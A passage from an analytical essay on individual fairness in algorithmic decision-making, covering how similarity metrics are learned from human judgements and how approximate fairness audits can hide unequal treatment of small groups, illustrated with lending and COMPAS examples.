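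The estimated distance between x and y is the difference between their distances from the representative r. By the triangle inequality, this estimate never exceeds the arbiter's distance by more than the tolerance. Ilvento observes that individual fairness only requires a metric not to overestimate distances, since a system that passes under smaller distances also passes under larger ones. Suppose the arbiter would put Ana and Ben 0.2 apart, Ben and Carla 0.5 apart, and Ana and Carla 0.7 apart. The estimate for Ana and Carla is 0.3 with Ben as representative and 0.7 with Ana. Ilvento combines several representatives by taking the largest estimate for each pair.

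The guarantee is relative to the arbiter's metric. If the arbiter puts two equally deserving people 0.3 apart because they live in different postcodes, an estimate of 0.3 counts as correct.

Underestimating distances doesn't cause violations of the Lipschitz condition, but it can still hurt a small group. Ilvento shows that choosing representatives at random preserves distances well for pairs in which at least one person is close to a representative. If a group makes up 10% of the population, ten random representatives will include none of its members about 35% of the time. If that happens and the arbiter places every member of the group 0.6 from each representative, the estimated distance between any two members is 0. The system then has to give the group's strongest applicants the same score as its weakest.

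### Ratings of defendants

Ilvento's paper is theoretical, but Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) collected people's judgements for *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*. COMPAS is a tool US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Wang and colleagues recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the answers of the 20 who passed their quality checks. Each rated the same 200 defendants from Broward County, Florida, on a five-point scale from extremely unlikely to extremely likely to reoffend within two years, and said whether each defendant should get bail.

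The researchers assumed that these ratings reflect an underlying metric, so that two defendants with the same rating are similar. They fitted Mahalanobis distances with three existing algorithms, using 140 defendants for training and 60 for testing, and repeated this ten times. The learned metrics predicted ratings from similar defendants slightly better than straight-line distance did, and reproduced comparisons of the form "a is closer to b than to c" much better.

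This shows that a metric can capture some of the pattern in people's ratings, but not that the pattern is fair. The respondents saw each defendant's demographic details as well as the criminal record. They earned a $0.10 bonus for each bail decision that matched whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend and lost $0.10 for each mismatch, which encouraged them to use anything predictive. If they rated one group as riskier than its record warranted, the method would treat the difference in ratings as a real difference between people. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues do not report distances by race.

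Earlier work gives little reason to expect such ratings to be fairer than the tool. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) report in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* that Dressel and Farid had online workers assess COMPAS defendants and concluded that the tool was no more accurate or fair than the workers.

The respondents disagreed widely about how a defendant's risk rating should affect bail. On average they would have granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but one respondent would have granted it to 76.5% of them and others to none. Ilvento's assumption that all arbiters agree would not hold for this panel.

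### Comparisons with mistakes

The method of Olson and colleagues, published in May 2026, uses only comparisons and allows respondents to make mistakes. Experts say whether i is more similar to j or to k, and their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, under which

P(answer is k) = exp(d²(i, j)) / [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))].

If j and k are equally far from i, experts choose each with 50% probability. If the squared distance to j is larger by 1, they choose k 73% of the time, and if it is larger by 2, 88% of the time. The metric d is a Mahalanobis distance with a low-rank matrix, so only a few combinations of features matter.

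The natural way to estimate K is to start with a guess and improve it by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that raise the probability of the observed answers. From a poor starting point this may fail, because the function it minimises is not convex. Olson and colleagues therefore calculate a starting point first:

1. For each person i, they use the comparisons to set up a random walk over the other people that visits those far from i more often. How often the walk visits each person gives an estimate of their distance from i, up to an unknown constant.
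2. They remove the constants by centring the table of estimates.
3. They find the few combinations of features that best explain the centred table, by solving an eigenvector problem. These combinations give a first estimate of K.

The function is well behaved near the true matrix, and gradient descent starts close enough to it to converge quickly. With n people and T steps, the error in the estimated matrix is at most a constant times (e^(−T) + 1/n). The proof assumes that the number of features is fixed and that experts answer a constant share of all possible questions.

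That share is large in practice. The experiments with artificial data used 120 people, and each possible question had a 50% chance of being included. Since the paper counts "j or k?" and "k or j?" as separate questions, this comes to about 840,000 answers, which would take nearly 1,200 hours at five seconds each. Fewer answers might be enough, but there was no need to limit the number because a computer generated them from a randomly chosen matrix of rank 3.

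In the model, the metric's scale also depends on how consistent the experts' answers are. If experts choose the same person 88% of the time instead of 73%, the estimated squared distances double and the distances grow by 41%. More consistent answers therefore produce a metric that permits larger differences in treatment. Olson and colleagues use the version of the Lipschitz condition with a multiplying constant, which can correct the scale, but the experts' answers do not determine its value.

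### Fairness under the estimated and the true metric

Olson and colleagues next trained a neural network to be individually fair under the estimated metric and measured its fairness under both metrics. Their main measure looks for a small change to each person's features that makes the network's prediction worse, then averages the ratio of the error after the change to the error before it. A value close to 1 indicates fairness. They also calculated the largest ratio of treatment distance to similarity distance for any pair of people, which is the smallest constant for which the Lipschitz condition would hold.

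| Data | Average measure, estimated metric | Average measure, true metric | Worst pair, estimated metric | Worst pair, true metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, moderately correlated features | 0.999 | 1.002 | 13.6 | 26.1 |
| Credit card default | 0.998 | 1.003 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Diabetes | 1.001 | 1.000 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Crime in US communities | 1.110 | 1.183 | 6.2 | 5.9 |

The averages differ by less than 1% on every dataset except the one on crime, where they differ by about 6%. The results for the worst pairs are less stable. On the artificial data in the first row, the worst violation is almost twice as large under the true metric as under the estimated one. Olson and colleagues explain that a maximum varies a lot by chance, and that small errors have a large effect when the distance in the denominator is close to 0. This is a good reason to summarize the whole system by the average,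 but the Lipschitz condition covers every pair, and a good average does not help the person in the worst one.

### Random error and shared bias

The "true" metric in the theorem is the one behind the answers. Suppose a critic's reference metric counts only merit, but all respondents answer as if living in different postcodes added 0.09 to the squared distance. Let K* be the reference matrix, K_A the one behind the answers and K̂ the estimate. Then

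‖K̂ − K*‖ ≤ ‖K̂ − K_A‖ + ‖K_A − K*‖.

The first term is random error, which shrinks towards 0 as the study grows. The second is shared bias, which stays at 0.09 however many answers the researchers collect. Two equally deserving applicants from different postcodes have a reference distance of 0. A small study might put them anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4 apart, and a large one would put them very close to 0.3 apart. For the population in the postcode example, the resulting metric permits a gap of 0.24 between the groups' average scores.

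A bias of this size would be hard to notice in any one respondent. Suppose i, j and k in a question have the same merit, but k lives in the other postcode. An unbiased respondent chooses j half the time, while under the Bradley–Terry model a respondent with this bias chooses j 52% of the time. In 500 such answers, chance alone typically shifts the share by about 2 percentage points, about as much as the bias does.

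Unlike random mistakes, disagreements between respondents do not cancel out. If the respondents' matrices differ only slightly, pooling everyone's answers gives an estimate close to the average of those matrices. The weight on postcode, k₂₂, is never negative for any respondent, so one respondent's answers cannot cancel the weight that another gives it.

| Respondents | Estimated distance between people with equal merit in different postcodes |
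|---|---|
| All ignore postcode | 0 |
| 10% put such people 0.3 apart | 0.09 |
| 50% put such people 0.3 apart | 0.21 |
| All put such people 0.3 apart | 0.30 |
| Half take 0.3 off merit in postcode 1, half add 0.3 | 0.30 |

Because the metric averages squared distances, one biased respondent in ten produces almost a third of the full effect. In the last row, the respondents' opposite biases cancel in k₁₂, so the metric no longer favours either postcode. But k₂₂ is still 0.09, so the postcodes remain 0.3 apart, and a lender could use that distance against either of them.

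### Extending a few judgements to a whole population

When experts can judge the similarity of only a few pairs, a method has to estimate the rest. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) does this for graphs, which are networks of linked items such as papers that cite each other. It starts from a list of only 20 to 50 pairs whose similarity is known, then alternates between two phases 15 times. The first phase trains a model to classify the items and penalises it for representing similar items differently. The second predicts which other pairs are similar and adds them to the list.

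In the reported settings, the method adds 10 pairs per round, so about 150 guessed pairs soon outnumber the original ones. One in five of the added pairs is random. Without the random pairs, the method keeps adding pairs among items it already has information about and hardly reaches the rest of the graph. But if the items were people, the random pairs would push the system to treat some arbitrarily paired people alike.

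Salganik and colleagues measure unfairness by adding up the squared differences between the model's outputs for every pair of test items, each weighted by how similar the two items are. On a graph of co-authors, this total was 91% lower than for an ordinary model, but the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell from 0.92 to 0.78. On Pubmed, a graph of medical papers, the total was 32% lower, with almost no loss of accuracy.

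These experiments cannot show which group would bear the errors. They treat the cosine similarity between the items' features as the true similarity, so they contain no human bias. The results are also totals, which can hide differences between groups. In a population where one group makes up 10%, about 19% of pairs include at least one of its members. If all pairs initially contributed equally and the other pairs improved by 40%, the total would fall by 32% even with no improvement for any pair that includes a member of the group. A breakdown by group would be feasible, since Salganik and colleagues cite an earlier method that balances individual fairness across demographic groups.

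The choice of initial pairs would matter too. The penalty applies only to pairs on the list, so omitting a pair has the same effect as assigning it a very large distance. If experts named only similar people within the same group, the first phase would not require equal treatment across groups, and the second phase would have no similar pairs from different groups to learn from.

Tsepenekas and Brugere (2022), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, identify more precisely who is likely to get inaccurate distances. They assume that distances within each group are known and ask experts about pairs from different groups. The error of their method depends on how many people are "rare", meaning that few others in their own group resemble them. They prove that for any method that uses a finite sample, the probability of a substantial error is at least roughly the share of rare people in whichever group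 has more of them. An immigrant with a foreign credit history might be rare. They expect such people to be uncommon, and their experiments support this, but rare people can still get inaccurate distances when the overall error rate is low. They also assume that the experts always give the true distance, so the result concerns only the errors that remain when the experts are unbiased.

### Whether better panels can remove the bias

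Fleisher accepts that human arbiters are a promising source of metrics, because moral philosophers also rely on judgements about particular cases. But he objects that people have systematic biases, often without knowing it. Collecting many judgements removes errors that point in different directions, but not ones that most people share. Economists faced the same problem when psychologists showed that people depart from rational choice in predictable ways. Some philosophers think people conceal these biases rather than being unaware of them, but Fleisher replies that concealed biases would distort the metric just as much. Ilvento's requirement that arbiters have no *explicit* biases therefore does not answer the objection.

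Choosing respondents carefully can partly address the problem. Researchers could recruit separate panels, for example one from each postcode, and estimate a metric for each instead of pooling the answers. Comparing the metrics would reveal biases that the panels do not share, including the opposite biases in the last row of the table, because k₁₂ would be negative for one panel and positive for the other. A regulator could also require a system to pass under every panel's metric, which is equivalent to using the smallest distance that any panel gives each pair. If one panel puts two applicants 0.3 apart and another puts them 0.05 apart, their scores can differ by at most 0.05.

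The drawback is that a single panel can make the lender ignore a difference that matters. If a panel wrongly considers credit history irrelevant, the lender has to give almost the same score to people with very different chances of repaying. Comparing panels also can't reveal a bias that they all share.

*Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (2018) offers some evidence that selection can work. In experiments with COMPAS data, an algorithm that chose which judge should decide each case produced less disparate impact than random assignment, even when half the judges were biased against a group. It worked better with a more diverse pool of judges. But the algorithm needed a group measure of fairness to choose them. Fleisher similarly recommends using learned metrics together with group criteria, which can reveal biases that only show up in aggregate. This seems the strongest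 reply, although it gives up the idea that a metric learned from people is enough to establish fairness.

### Metrics learned from predictions

A developer could avoid arbiters altogether by learning the metric from outcomes instead of opinions, for example by training a model to predict repayment and using its most predictive features to define the metric. Eva's two objections to this, the regress and the existence of equally accurate models, also apply to unintended unfairness, because a developer could run into either problem while trying only to be accurate.

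Defenders could stop the regress by testing the model that supplies the metric against some other fairness criterion. Eva finds this artificial, because if a predictive algorithm must satisfy the Lipschitz condition to be fair, that model should have to satisfy it too.

This solution seems better than Eva allows. The model that supplies the metric doesn't decide who gets a loan, and people can check its distances directly. A regulator could publish them, check whether they separate equally deserving people, and calculate how large a gap between groups they permit. Using one test for the metric and another for the decisions is not circular. It does require a judgement from outside the Lipschitz condition, but so does Eva's own criterion, which relies on someone having fairly measured each group's actual rate of the outcome.

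A developer with several equally accurate models might use whichever was finished first. Suppose one model relies on postcode and puts Ana and Ben 0.2 apart, while another relies on job history and puts them 0 apart. If most people in Ana's postcode belong to her group, this arbitrary choice determines how much unequal treatment the group can face.

Dwork and colleagues raise the idea of letting people choose the metric by which the system compares them with others. Eva objects that many people would be indifferent between metrics, and that someone optimistic about race relations might choose one that cannot detect racial bias. He also thinks it fanciful to expect human judgement to choose reliably between equally accurate models.

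A rule could instead require the developer to use, among equally accurate models, the one whose metric puts the groups closest together, as measured by the earthmover distance. In the example, this would probably be the model based on job history. Eva could correctly object that accuracy does not justify the rule's preference for group equality. But the preference only decides between models that predict repayment equally well, so the rule is a principled way to choose for anyone who cares about both accuracy and group equality.

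## Why approximate tests miss violations in small groups

Even a carefully chosen metric protects people only if someone checks the system's decisions against it. The Lipschitz condition applies to every pair of people, and a lender with 2,000 applicants has about 2 million pairs. Auditors therefore usually tolerate a small share of violations, average over many pairs, or compare each person with only a few others. These shortcuts all give a small group little weight, so a system can pass even if it violates the condition for most pairs within that group.

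### Why auditors rarely check every pair

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the population, so 50,000 people form about 1.25 billion pairs. Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues considered comparing every pair prohibitive for large datasets, so in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) they compared each person with the 100 nearest others instead. For 50,000 people, that is 5 million comparisons.

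A lender also has to treat future applicants fairly, but it doesn't have their records yet. Some software can prove that a model treats all possible similar inputs alike, but *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that such tools usually fail for neural networks with more than 1,000 neurons. Checking a sample can also miss violations. *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (Rothblum and Yona, 2018) points out that a system can satisfy the condition for every pair in its training data and still discriminate against a small part of the population that the data left out.

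They also prove that requiring perfect compliance can make an easy prediction task infeasible. Their proof uses two metrics that no efficient algorithm can distinguish, given a standard assumption from cryptography. One is the discrete metric, under which any predictions comply. The other gives each person a hidden counterpart at distance 0 who has the opposite true outcome. A system that complies with the second metric must give both people the same score, so its average error on them is one half. Since an efficient algorithm cannot tell which metric applies, it can guarantee compliance only if its predictions are hardly better than guesses under both.

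A small tolerance for violations makes accurate prediction possible under the second metric. Among 1,000 people, the counterparts form 500 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.1%. A system that predicts every outcome correctly violates the metric for all 500 pairs, which together include all 1,000 people, but it still passes a test that tolerates violations in 1% of pairs.

### What a tolerance of 1% can hide

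Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the population and an auditor draws two people at random. The chance that both belong to the minority is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. A test that tolerates violations in 1% of pairs can therefore pass even if every pair within the minority is a violation.

The table shows how this depends on the size of the group. The last two columns are for the case where no other pairs are violations.

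| Group's share of the population | Pairs within the group | Mixed pairs | Within-group pairs that can be violations | Mixed pairs that can be violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0025% | 0.995% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1.98% | 100% | 51% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 9.5% | 100% | 11% |
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 100% | 6% |
| 20% | 4% | 32% | 25% | 3% |

If a group is 0.5% of the population, pairs that include a member make up just under 1% of all pairs, so every one of them can be a violation without the test failing. For a group of 5%, the test is much better at detecting unequal treatment between the group and everyone else than within the group. If the lender took 0.3 off every member's score, about 69% of the pairs of a member and a non-member would violate the merit metric, as in the postcode example. Those violations would be 6.6% of all pairs, far more than the test tolerates.

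Violations within a group can still do serious harm. A lender with few records from a minority group might give the group's members nearly random scores. A lender could also deliberately accept the group's weaker applicants and reject its stronger ones, which is known as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Whether mixed pairs reveal such treatment depends on the metric. Suppose Ana and Ben belong to the minority and have the same merit, but Ana scores 0.2 and Ben 0.8. Under a metric that counts only merit, Carla, an equally deserving applicant from the majority, is at distance 0 from both. Her score must differ from Ana's or Ben's, so at least one of the two mixed pairs is a violation. Many applicants like Carla would push the total above the 1% tolerance. But if the metric also counts a proxy and puts Carla 0.3 away from both, she can score 0.5 and neither mixed pair is a violation. Ana and Ben's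 pair still is, but pairs within a small minority are too few to exceed the tolerance on their own.

Some definitions of similarity exclude pairs of people from different groups. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) assumes that two people from different protected groups are never similar, because the decision rules it studies apply different cut-offs to each group. A black and a white applicant with the same credit score can therefore receive very different chances without violating individual fairness. Small and colleagues cover such gaps with a separate criterion, which requires the chances available to one group to be available to the others. In their example, a method for equalising error rates gives some black applicants a 97.2% chance of a loan and some white applicants a 50% chance, and neither chance is available to the other group. An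 auditor who used their definition of similarity without the second criterion would miss this difference. If the minority is 5% of the population, only about 0.28% of the same-group pairs that remain would include any of its members.

Randomly sampling pairs doesn't help, because among 1,000 random pairs an auditor can expect only two or three in which both people belong to the minority, and there is an 8% chance of getting none.

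### Approximate metric-fairness

Rothblum and Yona define the tolerance precisely. A system M is (α, γ)-approximately metric-fair if, for two people x and y drawn at random from the population,

P( |Mx − My| > d(x, y) + γ ) ≤ α.

Here α is the share of pairs that may violate the condition, and γ is the margin by which a pair may exceed its distance without counting as a violation. Setting both to 0 gives the original condition, except for pairs that have no chance of being drawn.

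The margin γ slightly reduces what the tolerance can hide. Suppose all members of the minority are at distance 0 from one another and γ is 0.05. A pair is then a violation only if its two scores are more than 0.05 apart, so in a large group not every pair can be a violation. But if a system spreads the members evenly over 20 equally spaced scores from 0 to 1, 95% of the pairs are still violations.

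The definition does limit how many people can be involved in many violations. Rothblum and Yona prove that if α₁ × α₂ is at least α, then at most a share α₁ of people can each be in violation with more than a share α₂ of the population. If there were more such people, the chance of randomly drawing one of them, and then someone with whom they form a violation, would exceed α₁ × α₂ and therefore α, which the definition rules out.

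With α at 1%, at most 10% of people can be in violation with more than 10% of the population, and at most 2% with more than half of it. Rothblum and Yona conclude that the definition protects every group whose share of the population is significantly larger than α, meaning that its members are on average treated like similar people outside it. The 5% minority is large enough to benefit, since its average member can be in violation with at most 1% ÷ 5% = 20% of the population. But the minority is only 5% of the population, so each member could still be in violation with every other member. A group's share must exceed the square root of α, which here is 10%, to rule this out.

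An auditor could choose a smaller α, but the test would then need many more people. To ensure that no more than a tenth of the pairs within the minority are violations, α would have to fall by a factor of 40, to 0.025%. In Rothblum and Yona's bound, the sample size rises with the inverse square of the error allowed in α, so reducing that error by the same factor multiplies the bound by 1,600.

With this definition, nobody has to list the groups in advance, and a system that passes on a large enough sample will very probably come close to passing on the whole population. Rothblum and Yona write that this effectively rules out a "false facade" of fairness. That seems right for the population as a whole, but they acknowledge that individuals and small groups may still encounter discrimination. The definition also doesn't require the permitted violations to be spread evenly. The learning algorithms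 they propose search for an accurate system that passes, so if violations within one small group improve accuracy most, all the permitted violations can fall within that group.

Limiting the average violation can also miss unfairness within a small group. Rothblum and Yona's algorithms take this approach because counting violations leads to a difficult optimisation problem. They limit the average amount by which the difference between two people's scores exceeds the distance between them. Suppose all members of the 5% minority are equally deserving, so the distances between them are 0, but half score 0.1 and half score 0.9. Their scores differ by 0.4 on average. Only 0.25% of all pairs are within the minority, so these differences add just 0.0025 × 0.4 = 0.001 to the average over all pairs.

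### Metric multifairness

An auditor could avoid this dilution by testing the pairs within the minority separately. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, develop a definition that does this for many sets of pairs at once. It starts with a collection C of comparison sets, each containing some of the possible pairs. A system satisfies metric multifairness if, for every set S in C,

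average of |Mx − My| over S ≤ average of d(x, y) over S + τ,

where τ is a small allowance. Nobody has to know the whole metric. A panel of experts can estimate the distances for a random sample of pairs, and their estimates can contain random errors.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the collection. Kim and colleagues describe two groups, P and Q, of which P has better credit overall, although both include qualified people. Their example works with the following figures, in which distance is the difference in merit:

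| | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| Members with merit 0.8 | 80% | 20% |
| Members with merit 0.4 | 20% | 80% |
| Score given to every member | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Suppose C contains only three sets: pairs within P, pairs within Q, and pairs with one person from each. Within each group, everyone has the same score. Between the groups, 68% of pairs differ in merit by 0.4, so the average distance is 0.272, while the scores differ by only 0.25. The system passes with τ at 0, even though it scores the qualified members of Q below the unqualified members of P. If C also contained the pairs of qualified people from different groups, the system would fail, because their average distance is 0 and their scores differ by 0.25.

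Counting violations would reveal this problem even without the extra set, so the two definitions miss different problems. Of the mixed pairs, 32% have equal merit but different scores. If Q made up only 5% of the population, these would still be 3% of all pairs, more than a test with α = 1% allows.

Kim and colleagues recommend a large collection, extending well beyond the traditional protected groups. It could include every set that a simple computation can pick out, such as a short decision tree or a combination of a few features. They prove that if the average distance in a set is at most ε, then at least a share 1 − p of its pairs exceed their distances by no more than (ε + τ)/p. With ε and τ both at 0.01 and p at 0.2, at least 80% of the pairs exceed their distances by no more than 0.10, but up to 20% could exceed them by more.

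A set with a larger average distance can satisfy the definition even when some of its pairs are treated very differently. Suppose 1,000 pairs have an average distance of 0.10. The system can treat the two people in each of 950 pairs identically and the two people in each of the other 50 as differently as possible, because the average difference is then only 0.05. The definition guarantees nothing for sets outside the collection C. If C covers combinations of up to two features, a lender can give arbitrary scores to a group that only a combination of five features identifies, as long as the averages for the sets in C stay within their limits.

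Small groups also require more expert judgements. The number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of sets, but it is inversely proportional to the share of sampled pairs that the smallest set contains. If the experts judge random pairs, a set with 0.25% of them requires about 40 times as many judgements as one with 10%. Kim and colleagues note that whoever supplies the judgements can choose which pairs to sample, so a regulator could draw more pairs from a minority. This addresses the problem well, as long as the regulator knows which minority to sample.

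### Nearest-neighbour audits

Many audits do not sample pairs at all. A nearest-neighbour audit compares each person's outcome with the outcomes of the k people closest to them in feature space. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, describes such audits as widely used, since they are fast and work with any model. In the common version, the score for person i is

Aᵢ = 1 − (1/k) Σ |Mxᵢ − Mxⱼ|,

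where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours j. The consistency score of the system is the average of Aᵢ over all people. It equals 1 if the system treats everyone exactly like their neighbours.

The consistency score gives small groups more weight than counting pairs does. Members of a 5% minority contribute 5% of the score, but pairs within the minority make up only 0.25% of all pairs. The audit also finds many of the similar people a random sample would miss.

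However, it uses the distances only to select the neighbours. Multiplying every distance by 10 therefore doesn't change the score, but someone can still manipulate the score by rescaling one feature relative to the others. In the following example, the distance between two applicants is their difference in merit plus a fixed amount if they live in different postcodes, and k is 1.

| Applicant | Merit | Postcode | Decision | Nearest neighbour if postcode adds 0.1 | Nearest neighbour if postcode adds 0.3 |
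|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.70 | 1 | rejected | Ben (approved) | Carla (rejected) |
| Ben | 0.72 | 0 | approved | Ana (rejected) | Dan (approved) |
| Carla | 0.50 | 1 | rejected | Ana (rejected) | Ana (rejected) |
| Dan | 0.90 | 0 | approved | Ben (approved) | Ben (approved) |
| Consistency score | | | | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With the smaller weight, the audit compares Ana with Ben, who has almost the same merit but got the loan. Switching to the larger weight makes it compare each applicant only with someone from the same postcode, and the score rises from 0.50 to a perfect 1.00 even though the decisions are the same.

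A developer can make such a change without thinking of it as choosing a metric. For example, developers routinely divide each column of data by its standard deviation. If a column records a property as 0 or 1 and half the population has that property, this scaling puts people with and without it 2 units apart. If only 5% have it, they are about 4.6 units apart. The scaling therefore separates small groups from everyone else more than it separates large ones, which makes the audit more likely to compare members of a small group only with each other.

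An auditor can use a fixed distance instead of a fixed number of neighbours. Gupta and colleagues built a monitoring tool that stores a system's past decisions. When a new decision arrives, the tool searches for earlier people within a chosen distance who received a different outcome and lists them for a human expert to examine. In their tests, the tool took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision, even for models with more than 350 million parameters.

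The tool reports individual pairs, so a well-treated majority cannot dilute the violations in a small group. But the result depends on the metric. With a chosen distance of 0.15, the tool would report Ana and Ben if postcode adds 0.1, which puts them 0.12 apart, but not if it adds 0.3. Someone who isn't similar to any earlier applicant never triggers an alarm. Gupta and colleagues also note that a run without alarms doesn't prove a system fair, because the people it would treat unequally may not have applied yet.

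### How small errors in the records affect the score

Maity studies how much a nearest-neighbour audit can change if every record moves by at most ε, for example because of measurement errors, while the system's decisions stay the same. The answer depends on each person's separation margin:

γᵢ = (distance to the nearest person outside the neighbourhood) − (distance to the furthest neighbour).

The margin γᵢ is unrelated to the γ in approximate metric-fairness. If two people each move by at most ε, the distance between them changes by at most 2ε. The furthest neighbour can move away by at most 2ε and the nearest outsider can come closer by at most 2ε, so the margin shrinks by at most 4ε. If γᵢ is greater than 4ε, the person keeps the same neighbours and the same audit score. Maity gives an example with three people on a line in which the margin shrinks by exactly 4ε, so no smaller threshold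 would work in general.

In the example with four applicants, Ana is 0.12 from Ben and 0.20 from Carla when postcode adds 0.1. Ben is closer by a margin of 0.08, so he remains Ana's nearest neighbour as long as every record moves by less than 0.02. Tripling the weight on postcode has the same effect as moving every record in postcode 1 by 0.2, which is ten times that limit.

If the neighbours do change, Maity proves a limit on the effect. Let Rᵢ be the set of people who join or leave the neighbourhood, and let M be the largest possible size of a score for one comparison. Then

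change in Aᵢ ≤ (M/k) × (number of people in Rᵢ).

For the consistency score, M is 1. When k is 10, replacing one neighbour puts two people in Rᵢ, the one who leaves and the one who joins, so the limit is 0.2. That is twice as high as necessary for this score, because each comparison is between 0 and 1 and replacing one of ten neighbours can change their average by at most 0.1.

Maity tested these results on three datasets, Adult (census data on income), Bank Marketing, and COMPAS (data on reoffending). For each, Maity trained a simple model, shifted the records at random, and repeated the audit 30 times with 10 neighbours per person. The table gives the results for the largest shifts, with ε = 0.20.

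| Dataset | People who kept all their neighbours | Average number of people joining or leaving a neighbourhood | Average change in Aᵢ | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 76.5% | 0.52 | 0.0024 | 0.052 |
| Bank Marketing | 70.5% | 0.63 | 0.0015 | 0.063 |
| COMPAS | 51.5% | 2.20 | 0.0043 | 0.220 |

On COMPAS, almost half the people had at least one different neighbour, yet the average score for a person changed by less than half a percentage point. This is probably because the new neighbours were close to the old ones and received similar predictions.

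This is reassuring about random errors, but it does not show that the audit can withstand a deliberate change of scale. Maity's shifts had no preferred direction, whereas tripling the weight on postcode moves all residents of one postcode the same way. A few people's scores could also have changed by more than the small averages suggest. If all the change on COMPAS had affected 5% of the people, their scores would have changed by about 0.087 on average.

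Maity also compared different ways of combining the ten comparisons. Taking the median made the audit more stable than taking the worst one, but the median can miss violations. If a person receives the same treatment as six neighbours and the opposite treatment from the other four, the median comparison gives a perfect score of 1. Taking the worst comparison gives 0 and is closer to the Lipschitz condition, which a single pair can violate.

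### Changing the distance measure

*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* tests what happens when an auditor replaces the distance measure. In one simulation, a program hires a team of 100 people from applicants modelled on the Belgian population. In another, a program decides which card payments need an extra check for fraud. The researchers trained the programs for performance and statistical parity, then calculated individual fairness under three distance measures.

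Two of these measures, HEOM and HMOM, add up the differences in numerical features and count the mismatches in the other features. As the paper defines them, they are the same function, since √(x²) equals |x|, and their hiring results are identical. The experiment therefore compares only two distinct measures. The third measure, Bray–Curtis, divides the sum of the differences between two people's features by the sum of all their feature values.

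The paper concludes that the choice of similarity measure matters little in hiring and more in fraud detection. In hiring, it compared applicants with their five nearest neighbours and recorded the inconsistency as a penalty, where 0 is best. For the ten hiring policies it lists, the penalties under the two measures, Bray–Curtis and HEOM, differ by about a fifth at most. Even so, the measure can change which policy looks fairer. Under Bray–Curtis, one policy has a penalty of 20.0 and another 16.2, but under HEOM the first has 17.7 and the second 20.4.

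A score that compares all pairs in a window of recent decisions was more sensitive to the choice of distance measure. In hiring, its penalties were 43% to 75% higher under Bray–Curtis than under HEOM, which the paper notes as an exception to its conclusion. In fraud detection, the paper reports a large difference for this score and a bigger effect of the distance measure overall. It warns that the wrong measure can mislead anyone interpreting the results. Part of the difference may come from the definitions. The paper puts both measures into the same formula, although Bray–Curtis gives two identical people a value of 0 and the paper's converted version of HEOM gives them a value of 1.

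Another experiment reduced the share of foreign women among the applicants from 19% to 5%. The nearest-neighbour score was the fairness measure most sensitive to such changes in the population. The researchers suggest that members of a minority are more likely to have neighbours who are not very similar to them. If so, the audit is less informative for them, because when the system treats them differently from their neighbours, the lender or employer can point to real differences between the two.

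### Auditing anonymised data

Changing the records can have the same effect as changing the distance measure. Arcolezi and colleagues examined methods that protect privacy by making records less precise, for example by replacing an exact age with a ten-year range. The best known, k-anonymity, requires each record to be identical to at least k − 1 others in every feature that could help identify someone. This k is separate from the number of neighbours in the audit.

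Researchers trained models on original and anonymised data, repeated each experiment 40 times, and measured both individual and group fairness. On the Adult dataset, one measure of individual fairness averages the differences in prediction between each person and their 100 nearest neighbours, giving more weight to closer ones. This average fell almost to zero once at least ten people shared each record, which looks like a great improvement.

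The gaps between men and women grew when at least 100 people shared each record. The original model predicted a high income for men more often than for women, with a gap of 38 percentage points, and this gap rose to almost 68 points. Among people who actually had a high income, the gap in correct predictions rose from 20 points to nearly 80.

Arcolezi and colleagues attribute the better individual fairness scores mainly to the records becoming more alike. A model has to give identical records the same prediction, and the distance between them is 0 even if the people they describe differ. Anonymising data makes the feature space coarser, which changes the metric as well as the model. But the largest ratio of treatment distance to similarity distance, which depends on the worst pair, often got worse under k-anonymity. Arcolezi and colleagues warn that developers could present the better averages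 as evidence of fair treatment, and they recommend examining individual cases.

Anonymisation can also remove people from the audit. If a record is too unusual to match enough others, the procedure may delete it. Arcolezi and colleagues allowed it to delete up to 20% of the records. They note that deletion often affects outliers, so it may affect some groups more than others. An audit of the remaining records does not measure how the system would treat the people who were removed.

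### Missing results by group

Maity, the FAReL study, and Arcolezi and colleagues do not break their individual fairness scores down by group. The last two report how outcomes differ between groups, but not whether members of one group are more often treated differently from their neighbours. The claim that small groups can bear most of the undetected violations therefore rests on the arithmetic of pairs and on constructed examples, and these experiments have not measured how often it happens.

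Measuring consistency by group would take little extra work. A nearest-neighbour audit already calculates a score for each person, so an auditor who knows people's group membership only has to average the scores within each group. If members of a 5% minority averaged 0.50 and everyone else averaged 1.00, the overall consistency score would be 0.975, and only the separate averages would show which group was treated inconsistently.

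## Restrictions on the metric and what each one prevents

An audit can only check whether a system complies with the metric it is given. In the postcode example, the lender subtracts 0.3 from the score of everyone in postcode 1, and its declared metric permits this because it places the two postcodes 0.3 apart. Even a test of every pair would find no violation. Preventing the deduction requires limiting the lender's choice of metric or adding a second test.

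### Giving the choice to an outside body

Dwork and colleagues wanted a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply the metric. They also separated the vendor from the data by having a trusted data owner, such as the advertising network in their example, hold people's records and classify them on the vendor's behalf.

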